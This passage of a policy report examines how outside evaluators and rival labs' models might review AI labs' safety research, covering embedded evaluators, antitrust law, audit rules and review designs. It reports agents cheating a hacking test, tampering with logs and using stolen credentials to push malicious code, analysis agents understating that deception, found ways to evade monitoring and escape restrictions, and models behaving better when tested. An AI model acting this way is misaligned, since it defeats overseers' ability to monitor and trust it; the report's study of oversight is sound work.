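| OpenAI, Apollo | whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | agreed models, periods and questions; approved staff | OpenAI may redact confidential information, including supporting evidence |
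| OpenAI, METR | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of its monitoring, was still under discussion | samples of saved model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| OpenAI, Transluce | whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are sufficient | approved models, documents and staff | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
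| OpenAI, Goodfire | what happens inside models during training | "deep access", not defined further | Goodfire will publish findings, but mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers |

Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, teaches models much of their skill as agents. Within the chosen run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments.

Apollo has published the most detail. Its six-person team will work inside OpenAI for four months and test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), Apollo may consult code, training data, logs and intermediate versions of the models. OpenAI can withhold material for security, intellectual property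 or technical difficulty, but it agreed not to withhold material just because it is unfavourable.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an unusual rule about what Apollo learns from conversations. When an employee tells Apollo, for example, that a monitoring program stopped working for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, such as from a log. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

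Critics say none of this amounts to employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams too, and cites a footnote in which OpenAI admits that METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR had proposed in October.

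OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that the programme also supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of assessors, but he notes that the announcement doesn't mention Altman's promise and concludes that the programme falls short of it.

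That conclusion seems right, since an employee doesn't normally need permission to speak to a colleague. For a critique of one paper, though, narrow access might be enough. A critic of Lab A's lie detector might not need Lab A's Slack messages if it had the code, the data and the full record of experiments. But if Lab A chose what went into that record, it could leave out the failed attempts.

Two papers from January 2026 offer scales for comparing such arrangements. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for evaluators who test for dangerous abilities. At the lowest, evaluators can prompt a model but know little else about it, and at the highest they can inspect its weights and receive comprehensive information. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of particular systems over a limited time to continuous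 checks that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. METR's arrangement at Anthropic appears to rank higher on both scales than Apollo's at OpenAI, because it covers more of the company and does not depend on a list of approved employees. It is still far from the top of the second scale, because METR works on computers that Anthropic provides.

### What outsiders found

Outsiders have criticised labs' reasoning as well as their models. The closest example to a critique of a research paper dates from 2025, when OpenAI was preparing to release its gpt-oss models. Its researchers had trained the models to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders had the resources to repeat the work, so OpenAI asked several to criticise it and, over several weeks, shared test transcripts and training details with them. OpenAI's *Strengthening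 our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the reviewers found gaps that mattered to the company's decisions and that it changed the final training process in response. OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it rejected the others. This is OpenAI's own account, but METR, one of the reviewers, also published a summary of its recommendations. Lab A wants the same kind of review for its lie detector, with a rival's model doing some of the reading.

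METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. For the first review, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees. In March 2026 it reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work. METR (2026) had the unredacted text and thought that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly. According to a machine-written summary on PulseAugur, METR's main disagreements were that some misbehaviour might have gone unnoticed and that the model might behave better when it recognised a test, which would weaken Anthropic's evidence of good behaviour. Both objections challenge an inference, and a good critic could also raise them from a paper.

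Inside access does not always let a reviewer check the evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey. METR (2026) had seen some of this material through other work, but it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out of the report. By the autumn METR had much more material, and it studied internal data for about 11 weeks to assess how fast Anthropic is moving. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR's assessment mostly gave the public an independent judgement of facts that Anthropic already had.

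METR has found weaknesses that labs did not know about by attacking their monitoring systems. In March 2026, it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of its agents and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. In a similar exercise at OpenAI that summer, METR and Redwood found a method that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. They also found a way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page account, while the public received a broad summary. The two evaluators could not disclose on their own what OpenAI had redacted, though they expected more openness in future.

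METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the exercise most relevant to cross-lab critique, because four competitors (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) took part. They let METR test internal models, read the models' private reasoning and examine unpublished evidence. METR concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments", as 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* puts it. In a rogue deployment, agents run without the company's knowledge or control, for example to obtain more computing power for themselves. The Decoder reports that METR also documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major companies.

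No single lab could have made that comparison. backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's explanation that it wrote a private report for each company. The companies could approve which unpublished evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. So one evaluator has already held four rivals' secrets at once, with their consent. That is most of what a neutral place for cross-lab critique would need.

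Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had already traced the attack to its own agents, which were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what the three learned about the agents' aims. The agents found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheated answers. They also tried to tamper with logs.

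OpenAI limited the investigation mostly to 7–13 July and to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The causes of that behaviour were out of scope. The investigators also couldn't question the main model involved, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers. They planned to spend two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice when the data proved insufficient.

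### Who pays the evaluators

On 18 September 2026, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". The letter says evaluators should not belong to or take direction from leading AI companies, do other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on their findings.

The same day, Anthropic announced that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, would evaluate and attack Anthropic's models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, though it thinks such money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also agreed in December 2025 to train about 30,000 of its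 staff to use Claude and to bring Claude to its clients, so it earns money when Anthropic's products do well. This is hard to reconcile with the letter's condition on other business, though Accenture may still do honest and competent work.

METR comes closer to the letter's standard. It says it accepts no payment for assessing risks, and it reported in August that donors had committed around $71 million over the previous six months. The labs do give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A lab that dislikes METR's findings could also decline to invite it back. No published term guarantees METR future access, even at Anthropic, where it has the right to publish its findings.

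OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, and some decline. It says no payment depends on the result, so it meets at least that condition of the letter. Goodfire's case is more complicated. According to a report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work. Anthropic was also among Goodfire's investors in 2025.

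An evaluator that arranged cross-lab critique would need to be independent of both labs. Lab A needs to know that the evaluator won't soften objections from Lab B's model to please Lab A's managers, or pass Lab A's secrets to Lab B. For example, a consultancy that earns much of its income from services built on Claude would be an awkward choice to handle OpenAI's unpublished research.

The evaluator's security matters as much as its motives. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information and has increased its spending on security. Disclosing such incidents is a good sign, but an evaluator that holds several labs'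 secrets would attract more determined attackers.

### Six people and 100,000 transcripts

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs responds that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He notes that large banks get teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time just keeping up with what Anthropic produces.

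The numbers support him. Six people reviewing transcripts for 40 hours a week, at ten minutes per transcript, would get through 1,440 a week, about 1.4% of the roughly 100,000 that Anthropic's monitoring sends to automated review.

Outside evaluators also delegate reading to models. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack wrote that they had to rely heavily on AI agents for their analysis, and that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' reports "were often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". OpenAI provided the model time for the work, worth about $400,000 at API prices.

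Most of those analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the attack. In the case the investigators describe most fully, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under an innocent description. The analysis agent that read the transcript did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to check, it replied that the first may have exaggerated the problem, since the other attacking agents had approved the plan. The investigators did not see either analysis agent lie outright, and they had no specific evidence that either understated the deception on purpose.

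Outsiders ran the investigation, but OpenAI's own models did much of the reading. If GPT models tend to excuse behaviour that other GPT models engage in, an evaluator who relies on them will have the same weakness and may not notice it. The three investigators caught this example by reading the transcript themselves, but they could not read everything that 1,200 agents had written.

### May an evaluator use another lab's model?

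No public rule seems to cover whether the investigators could have given the same transcripts to Claude. They didn't say whether OpenAI had forbidden it or connecting another company's model was too much trouble in six days. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced that its evaluators may run a competitor's model over its confidential material, and there is no public case of an evaluator doing so.

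The contract terms that OpenAI published in November 2025 suggest that its assessors would need permission to show an unpublished paper to a rival's model. Assessors must use confidential information only for their services to OpenAI and not disclose it to others. Sending the paper to Anthropic's API would put it on Anthropic's servers, which OpenAI could reasonably call disclosure. The published excerpts contain no exception for AI tools. They come from agreements for testing models before release, and the agreements of November 2026 may differ.

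The same terms would hinder an evaluator who wanted to use OpenAI's model to criticise somebody else's research. They make the outputs of OpenAI's unreleased models confidential. If METR had early access to a new GPT model and used it to criticise Anthropic's lie detector, it could not share the criticism with Anthropic without OpenAI's written consent. Outputs of released models are less restricted, but the no-compete clause applies, and OpenAI could ask whether METR was helping a competitor.

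METR has strict rules about which people can see confidential information. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can see its answers. Staff learn not to confirm even that they lack access to something, because that can reveal who has it. METR's published description of these rules doesn't specify which companies' models may process a lab's material. But METR keeps a lab's files from most of its own staff, which suggests it would not send them to another lab without asking.

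Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all given METR working accounts for their models, but these accounts may be of little use in an embedded evaluation. During the 2026 exercise at OpenAI, the evaluators used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. An evaluator on Lab A's laptop can reach Lab B's model only if Lab A allows the connection.

Lab A therefore has to give permission whichever evaluator it invites. An open-weight model on Lab A's own servers would be the easiest to approve. For a closed model, Lab A would have to approve the account and the files, and Lab B would have to accept that an evaluator is using its model to help a competitor. The two labs would not have to negotiate directly, which may be the main benefit of using an evaluator.

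Labs and evaluators are still settling what access should include, so they could address the choice of models now. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR could also ask labs to state which models an evaluator may use and to let the evaluator publish the answer. Readers would then know whether the evaluator had relied on the host lab's own models to read the material.

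The Hugging Face transcripts would make a good trial. The investigators know of at least one case in which an analysis agent understated a deception, and a search by hand would find more. With OpenAI's consent, they could give the same transcripts to Claude and to an open-weight model and count how many of these deceptions each one reported plainly. OpenAI has already published a long account of the attack, so a few dozen selected transcripts would reveal much less than an unpublished training method.

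## What do competition law and audit laws allow or require?

Two labs that use an outside evaluator don't have to negotiate with each other. If they agree directly to criticise each other's safety research, competition law applies because the agreement is between competitors. Labs often cite this law as a reason for caution. It probably allows more cooperation than they attempt, but it gives a lab little help if its rival refuses to take part. The new audit rules don't help much either, because they require outside scrutiny of labs but not the use of another lab's model.

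### When an agreement between rivals is illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing each agreement's harm to competition against its benefits.

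In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court held that companies can't defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition is dangerous. A professional body had forbidden engineers to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. Two labs that agreed to delay their models for safety reasons could have the same problem. The two labs would be much better placed if they only criticised each other's papers, because they could argue that this improves research and neither lab would have promised to sell less.

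Suppose Lab A and Lab B each give the other's safety team an account for submitting unpublished papers to its model. Each lab still sets its own prices and release dates, so a court would very probably apply the rule of reason. It would ask what the labs learn about each other's plans, because exchanging sensitive information can violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act if it weakens competition, even without an agreement on prices.

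This is why sharing unpublished research carries more risk than testing released models. Anyone can buy access to a released model, so Lab B's managers learn little from testing it that they couldn't have found out anyway. An unpublished paper might mention that Lab A's next model is due in March and uses twice the computing power of the last one, and Lab B could adjust its own launch in response. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may be why Anthropic and OpenAI tested only public models in 2025. That is a guess, and the labs' wish to keep unreleased work secret would also explain it.

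The antitrust risk falls if only the rival's model, and none of its staff, reads the paper. Antitrust law concerns what the people who run competing companies learn and agree to, and they learn almost nothing from a request their staff can't read. The precautions that protect Lab A's secrets, such as zero retention and a record of who opened its files, would therefore also help its antitrust lawyers. The ratings below are a rough reading of the law, and the details of a real agreement could change them.

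| What Lab A and Lab B agree | Antitrust risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each may send published papers to the other's model | very low | no secrets change hands |
| Each safety team may test the other's released models | low | other customers can buy similar access |
| Each may submit unpublished papers that only the model reads | fairly low | the rival's managers learn little |
| Staff read each other's training plans and release dates | high | the information could affect what each lab builds and when |
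| Neither releases a model until the other's critic approves it | very high | this looks like an agreement to limit output |

The labs can avoid the last problem by stating in the contract that each remains free to ignore the criticism. They should also be ready to offer similar terms to smaller developers, who might otherwise complain that the largest labs had formed an exclusive group.

### Guidance or an exemption?

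Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* attributes labs' worry about a seemingly manageable risk to the effort of finding out what the law allows. The analysis depends on the facts of each case, so company lawyers can't give researchers general permission to contact their counterparts at other labs, and busy researchers don't ask. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. The article, written by people who helped to develop the bill it recommends, accepts that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also discourage labs from working together.

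The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) added to the uncertainty in December 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 they asked for comments on new guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to include safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly called for slower AI development and a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain safety conversations. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who said he was giving his personal opinion, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulation and an antitrust exemption together. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also reports that OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for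 a waiver. OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks.

Other officials were more encouraging about cooperation, though not about an exemption. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". He alluded to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyber threats. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security.

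Lab A and Lab B could seek more certainty in several ways:

- **A business review letter.** The labs describe their plan to the Justice Department, which tells them how it would apply the law. This often takes months, which is too slow for an emergency but acceptable for a standing arrangement to review papers.
- **General guidance.** New guidelines could cover every lab at once. They would not bind private plaintiffs or state authorities, though courts might find them persuasive.
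- **The National Cooperative Research and Production Act.** This existing law guarantees that qualifying joint research gets the rule of reason, and it can limit a winning plaintiff to its actual losses instead of three times that amount. It excludes agreements to restrict output. Just Security's authors think it seldom suits informal contact between researchers, but a written agreement to exchange critiques might qualify.
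- **A new exemption.** The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which senators from both parties introduced on 23 July, would protect exchanges of information or assistance about defined AI security risks.

The Senate bill would fit Lab A's lie detector fairly well. One risk it defines is that an AI system will substantially reduce people's ability to oversee or control it, including by deception. Its definition of "assistance" includes software and data, so it seems to cover access to Lab B's model. But whoever receives assistance must use it for a security purpose and have internal controls against other uses. If sued, the labs would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of the exchange served another purpose.

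That could be hard to prove. If Lab B's criticism leads Lab A to train a more honest chatbot, that chatbot may also sell better. A court might regard the extra sales as a side effect, but a competitor's lawyer would argue they were a second purpose. The bill would not override Lab B's no-compete clause or oblige Lab B to help. It also wouldn't protect boycotts, in which several labs act together to shut out another developer.

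Critics doubt that labs need a new antitrust exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked unnamed antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, though many welcomed guidance. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

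These objections are mostly about coordinated slowdowns, which resemble a cartel far more than an exchange of critiques does. Guidance with one worked example would probably be enough for such an exchange, and a business review letter could serve in the meantime. Congress would have a stronger reason to act if labs got a clear answer but still refused to exchange critiques, and named private lawsuits as the obstacle.

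### Could Lab A force Lab B to sell?

American law generally lets a company choose its customers. Section 2 of the Sherman Act limits that freedom for companies that have or nearly have a monopoly and use their power to exclude rivals.

Lab A's best precedent is *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985). The owner of three of Aspen's four ski areas ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell lift tickets to that rival even at the retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger owner because a jury could conclude that it had given up sales in order to hurt a smaller competitor. Lab A could argue that Lab B sells API access to almost anyone and used to sell it to Lab A, but now refuses Lab A's offer to pay.

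Lab B has a stronger reply. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability and warned that forced sharing can weaken the incentive to invest. Lab B could also cite the risk of distillation or a shortage of computing power as ordinary business reasons for refusing. Most importantly, Lab A would have to show that Lab B has monopoly power, even though several labs sell strong models. Lab A might argue that no other model family can replace Lab B's as a second opinion, but courts rarely treat one company's product as a market of its own.

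European law is somewhat more open to such claims. Article 102 of the EU's main treaty forbids companies from abusing a dominant position. Under *Bronner* (1998), a refusal to share infrastructure is normally an abuse only if rivals cannot do without it. But in a 2025 case about a car-charging app that Google had kept off Android Auto, the EU's Court of Justice held that this test doesn't apply to a platform its owner has opened to other companies. Lab A could argue that Lab B's public API is such a platform. It would still have to prove that Lab B is dominant, and Lab B could defend a refusal on security grounds.

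In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into Meta's policy of keeping rival AI assistants off WhatsApp, and in February 2026 it told Meta that the policy appeared to break EU law. That case is about reaching customers through a dominant messaging service, whereas Lab A would be asking to use a rival's product and could not point to comparable dominance.

Lab A could challenge the no-compete clause separately, without proving a monopoly, because the clause is an agreement. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a software licence forbade customers to develop competing programs for 99 years. A federal appeals court called this a misuse of copyright and refused to enforce the copyright against a company that had copied the program. Lab A could also argue that newcomers have few alternatives if all the leading labs impose similar terms.

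Lab B would answer that it couldn't safely sell access if customers could use it to copy the model, and courts generally accept restraints that a legitimate sale reasonably needs. Like Lab B's other reasons for the clause, this one justifies a ban on distillation better than a ban on acting on criticism. Similarity alone doesn't make several labs' clauses illegal, but evidence that the labs had agreed on them would change the case completely.

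Even a successful challenge would take years and might not restore Lab A's account, so it would do better to use another lab's model or an open-weight one.

### What the audit rules ask for

Illinois has the strictest American audit rule. Its legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the first state law to require independent audits of leading AI developers. The yearly audits begin in 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

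Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the auditor must have demonstrated competence and that neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit but can't make payment depend on the result. It must give the auditor all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The public gets a summary and a copy of the report without trade secrets or security-sensitive details, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The developer keeps the full report for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years.

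This law requires only one auditor. An auditor that wanted to use another lab's model to help read Lab A's files would be wise to get Lab A's consent first, as an embedded evaluator would. Federal rules could also replace the Illinois audit. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* notes that a developer can comply by meeting designated federal requirements instead.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories commit to having qualified outside evaluators test these models in addition to their own tests, with exceptions, for example when a company has searched early and found nobody suitable. The code refers to evaluators in the plural but doesn't require the use of another lab's model. Signatories send their safety framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office, whose staff must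 protect trade secrets. When signatories publish summaries of these documents, they may remove sensitive commercial information.

Two California bills from 2025 take other approaches. As introduced, SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. A developer would need only one certificate, which would give it some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and would give the public a way to report misconduct, but it would not set how many reviewers a lab needs.

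In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that creates no legal duty. According to the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which reproduces much of the text, each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and a board committee that receives the findings. None of these steps involves publication, so they pose little risk to trade secrets, but outsiders may learn nothing. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or test method, though the companies will meet regularly to set standards.

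| Rule | Force | Outside reviewers | Handling of trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | binding | one auditor, every year | auditor sees unredacted material; public report omits secrets |
| EU code of practice | voluntary way to comply with a binding law | qualified outside evaluators, with exceptions | fuller reports to the AI Office; summaries for the public |
| White House accord | voluntary | one auditor or evaluator | findings go to a board committee |

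These rules have auditors check whether a company's controls work or how its model behaves. An auditor could satisfy them without asking whether a safety paper's conclusions follow from its data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to review by several parties, suggesting that auditors form consortia where one organisation lacks the expertise. It also proposes showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site, or having an AI system summarise it. If Lab B's model wrote the summary inside Lab A's building, the auditor would also get a rival model's view of the material.

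A lab can also bind itself to cross-lab critique by including it in its safety framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that what counts as a violation is still unclear. Illinois also penalises developers that don't follow their own frameworks. If Lab A promised in its framework that another lab's model would review every safety case before a major release, regulators could hold it to that. The threat of a fine also gives Lab A a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the 12 frameworks they studied used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, and seven scored zero on involving even an internal auditor.

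## Which arrangements could make review by several labs' models routine?

No law requires a lab to show its safety research to a rival's model, so the practice will spread only if labs find an arrangement they can accept. Software companies have already solved the technical part and offer products in which one lab's model reviews the work of another lab's model.

### Products that pair two labs' models

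Rubber Duck, an experimental feature of GitHub's programming assistant Copilot, lets a GPT model review Claude's plan before Claude writes any code, when mistakes are easier to fix. In one of GitHub's examples, the reviewer found that a proposed scheduler would start and then exit immediately without running any jobs. In May 2026, GitHub added the reverse pairing, with Claude reviewing GPT (GitHub, 2026).

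GitHub tested the feature on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems from real projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a GPT-5.4 reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. The gain was largest on long problems that involved several files. But GitHub gave no figure for Sonnet reviewing its own work, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from using a reviewer from another model family rather than from having any review.

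Microsoft has a similar feature called Critique in the research agent of Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Microsoft, GPT drafts a report and Claude checks its completeness and citations. To use Critique, customers must be in the company's early-access programme and their administrator must allow Anthropic's models. General release was still "in development" when Microsoft (2026) last updated its public roadmap on 4 August. Another mode, Model Council, has GPT and Claude research the same question separately, then summarises how their results compare.

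Microsoft reports in *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program* that Critique scored 7 points above the best earlier system on DRACO, a test of 100 research tasks. That system was Perplexity's research tool running Claude Opus 4.6, so the comparison doesn't show how much Claude's review added to GPT's draft. The Decoder points out that Microsoft also left OpenAI's newer research tool out of the comparison.

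These products show that OpenAI and Anthropic tolerate a third company passing one lab's output to the other's model. However, Microsoft holds the contracts with both labs, and the typical customer is a business that doesn't build models. A lab that tried to review its own safety research this way could lose access, as xAI's staff did when they used Claude through Cursor.

Academic researchers freely combine models from different labs. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) had models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google jointly decide which errors each AI reviewer had found. The American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have agreed to add assessments by a commercial AI tool, Refine.ink, to their journals' submission process. In the labs' own safety work, the best-documented cases are of models checking others from the same family, such as Claude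 looking for cheating by Claude agents.

### Five designs

| Design | Who sees the unpublished research | What it removes | What it leaves | Who pays | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal accounts for safety work | Lab B's servers | doubt about the no-compete clause; sudden cutoffs | secrets on a rival's servers | each lab, or the labs barter | Lab A submits commercial work; Lab B supplies a weaker model |
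| Evaluator runs a panel of several labs' models | the evaluator; the model providers, for files Lab A approves | direct negotiation between labs; Lab A's choice of critic | some risk of leaks; need for several permissions | Lab A, donors or a pooled fund | Lab A withholds files; the evaluator softens its verdict to be invited back |
| Neutral host, with research and models under seal | only the sealed machine | most secrecy problems on both sides | immature hardware; Lab B's reluctance | membership dues or government | Lab B sends an old model; Lab A harvests the answers as training data |
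| Private panel of open-weight models | only Lab A | contracts, cutoffs, filters and leaks | weaker critics; no outside check | Lab A | Lab A keeps only the lenient critics |
| Publication first | nobody, until everyone does | secrecy, and most contract problems for academics | delay; whatever Lab A never publishes | whoever runs the critic | Lab A publishes only its strongest work; critics flood it with complaints |

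Reciprocal accounts are the simplest arrangement to set up. Lab A and Lab B sign an agreement that names the researchers and projects and limits the number of requests. Each then opens an account for the other's safety team, separate from any commercial contract, so that a dispute over coding tools doesn't close it. Charnock and colleagues mention temporary accounts that expire automatically, which auditors use in other industries. These might reassure Lab B's lawyers, because nobody would have to revoke access. The 2025 tests between Anthropic and OpenAI worked in much the same way for a few weeks. But Lab A's paper would still pass through a competitor's computers, so Lab A would probably withhold its training details.

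An evaluator such as METR could hold the accounts instead. Lab A would give its files to the evaluator, which would choose the critics, run them, sort their objections and publish a verdict. Lab B would deal only with the evaluator and might not need to know which lab had written the paper, though the contents would often reveal this.

A neutral host could run the review in a building that neither lab controls. Lab A would send its encrypted research, and Lab B would send its model's encrypted weights. Sealed hardware (confidential computing) would decrypt both, run the review, send Lab A a list of objections and erase everything else. Limiting the length of that list would make it harder for Lab A to collect training data from Lab B's model. The host would also need to check that Lab B had sent its current model. No such host exists for AI labs, and the technology for protecting Lab B's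 weights is still new, so this arrangement is probably years from routine use.

Lab A can set up the open-weight panel by itself. It would download models from several families, measure how many planted flaws each one finds, and run the best on a disconnected server, where they could read everything. The choice of model matters a great deal. Zubeldia and colleagues tested two small open-weight reviewers, with about 8 and 14 billion parameters, and they found less than 3% of the planted errors even though their developers had adapted them to criticise papers. The largest open-weight models are far more capable and only a few months behind the best closed ones.

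Even if the open-weight panel's critics are capable enough to find a serious fault, Lab A can ignore it without anyone outside the lab knowing.

Publishing first would make that harder. Lab A would release the paper with its code and data, anyone could criticise it with any model, and Lab A would answer the objections in public. But nobody would have to criticise the paper, and those who did could send dozens of poor machine-written objections. Lab A could offer a reward for each serious fault it confirms, which would give critics a reason to check their claims before sending them.

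Labs could combine these designs. An open-weight panel could read every paper at an early stage, and Lab A could save the evaluator's panel for the few papers that support a decision to release a model. The evaluator's panel needs no new technology, but several parties would have to sign agreements to set it up.

### How nuclear operators inspect each other

Other industries have had to decide how much competitors may see of one another's safety problems, and the American nuclear industry has let them see more than most. After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that evaluates their plants. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the US commission's report on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how INPO worked at that time.

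INPO inspected each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks preparing, two weeks at the site and one or two more writing and reviewing its report. About a third of the team were permanent INPO inspectors, another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were staff from other utilities who joined for that inspection only. So people from other companies walked around the plant, watched its operators and read its records.

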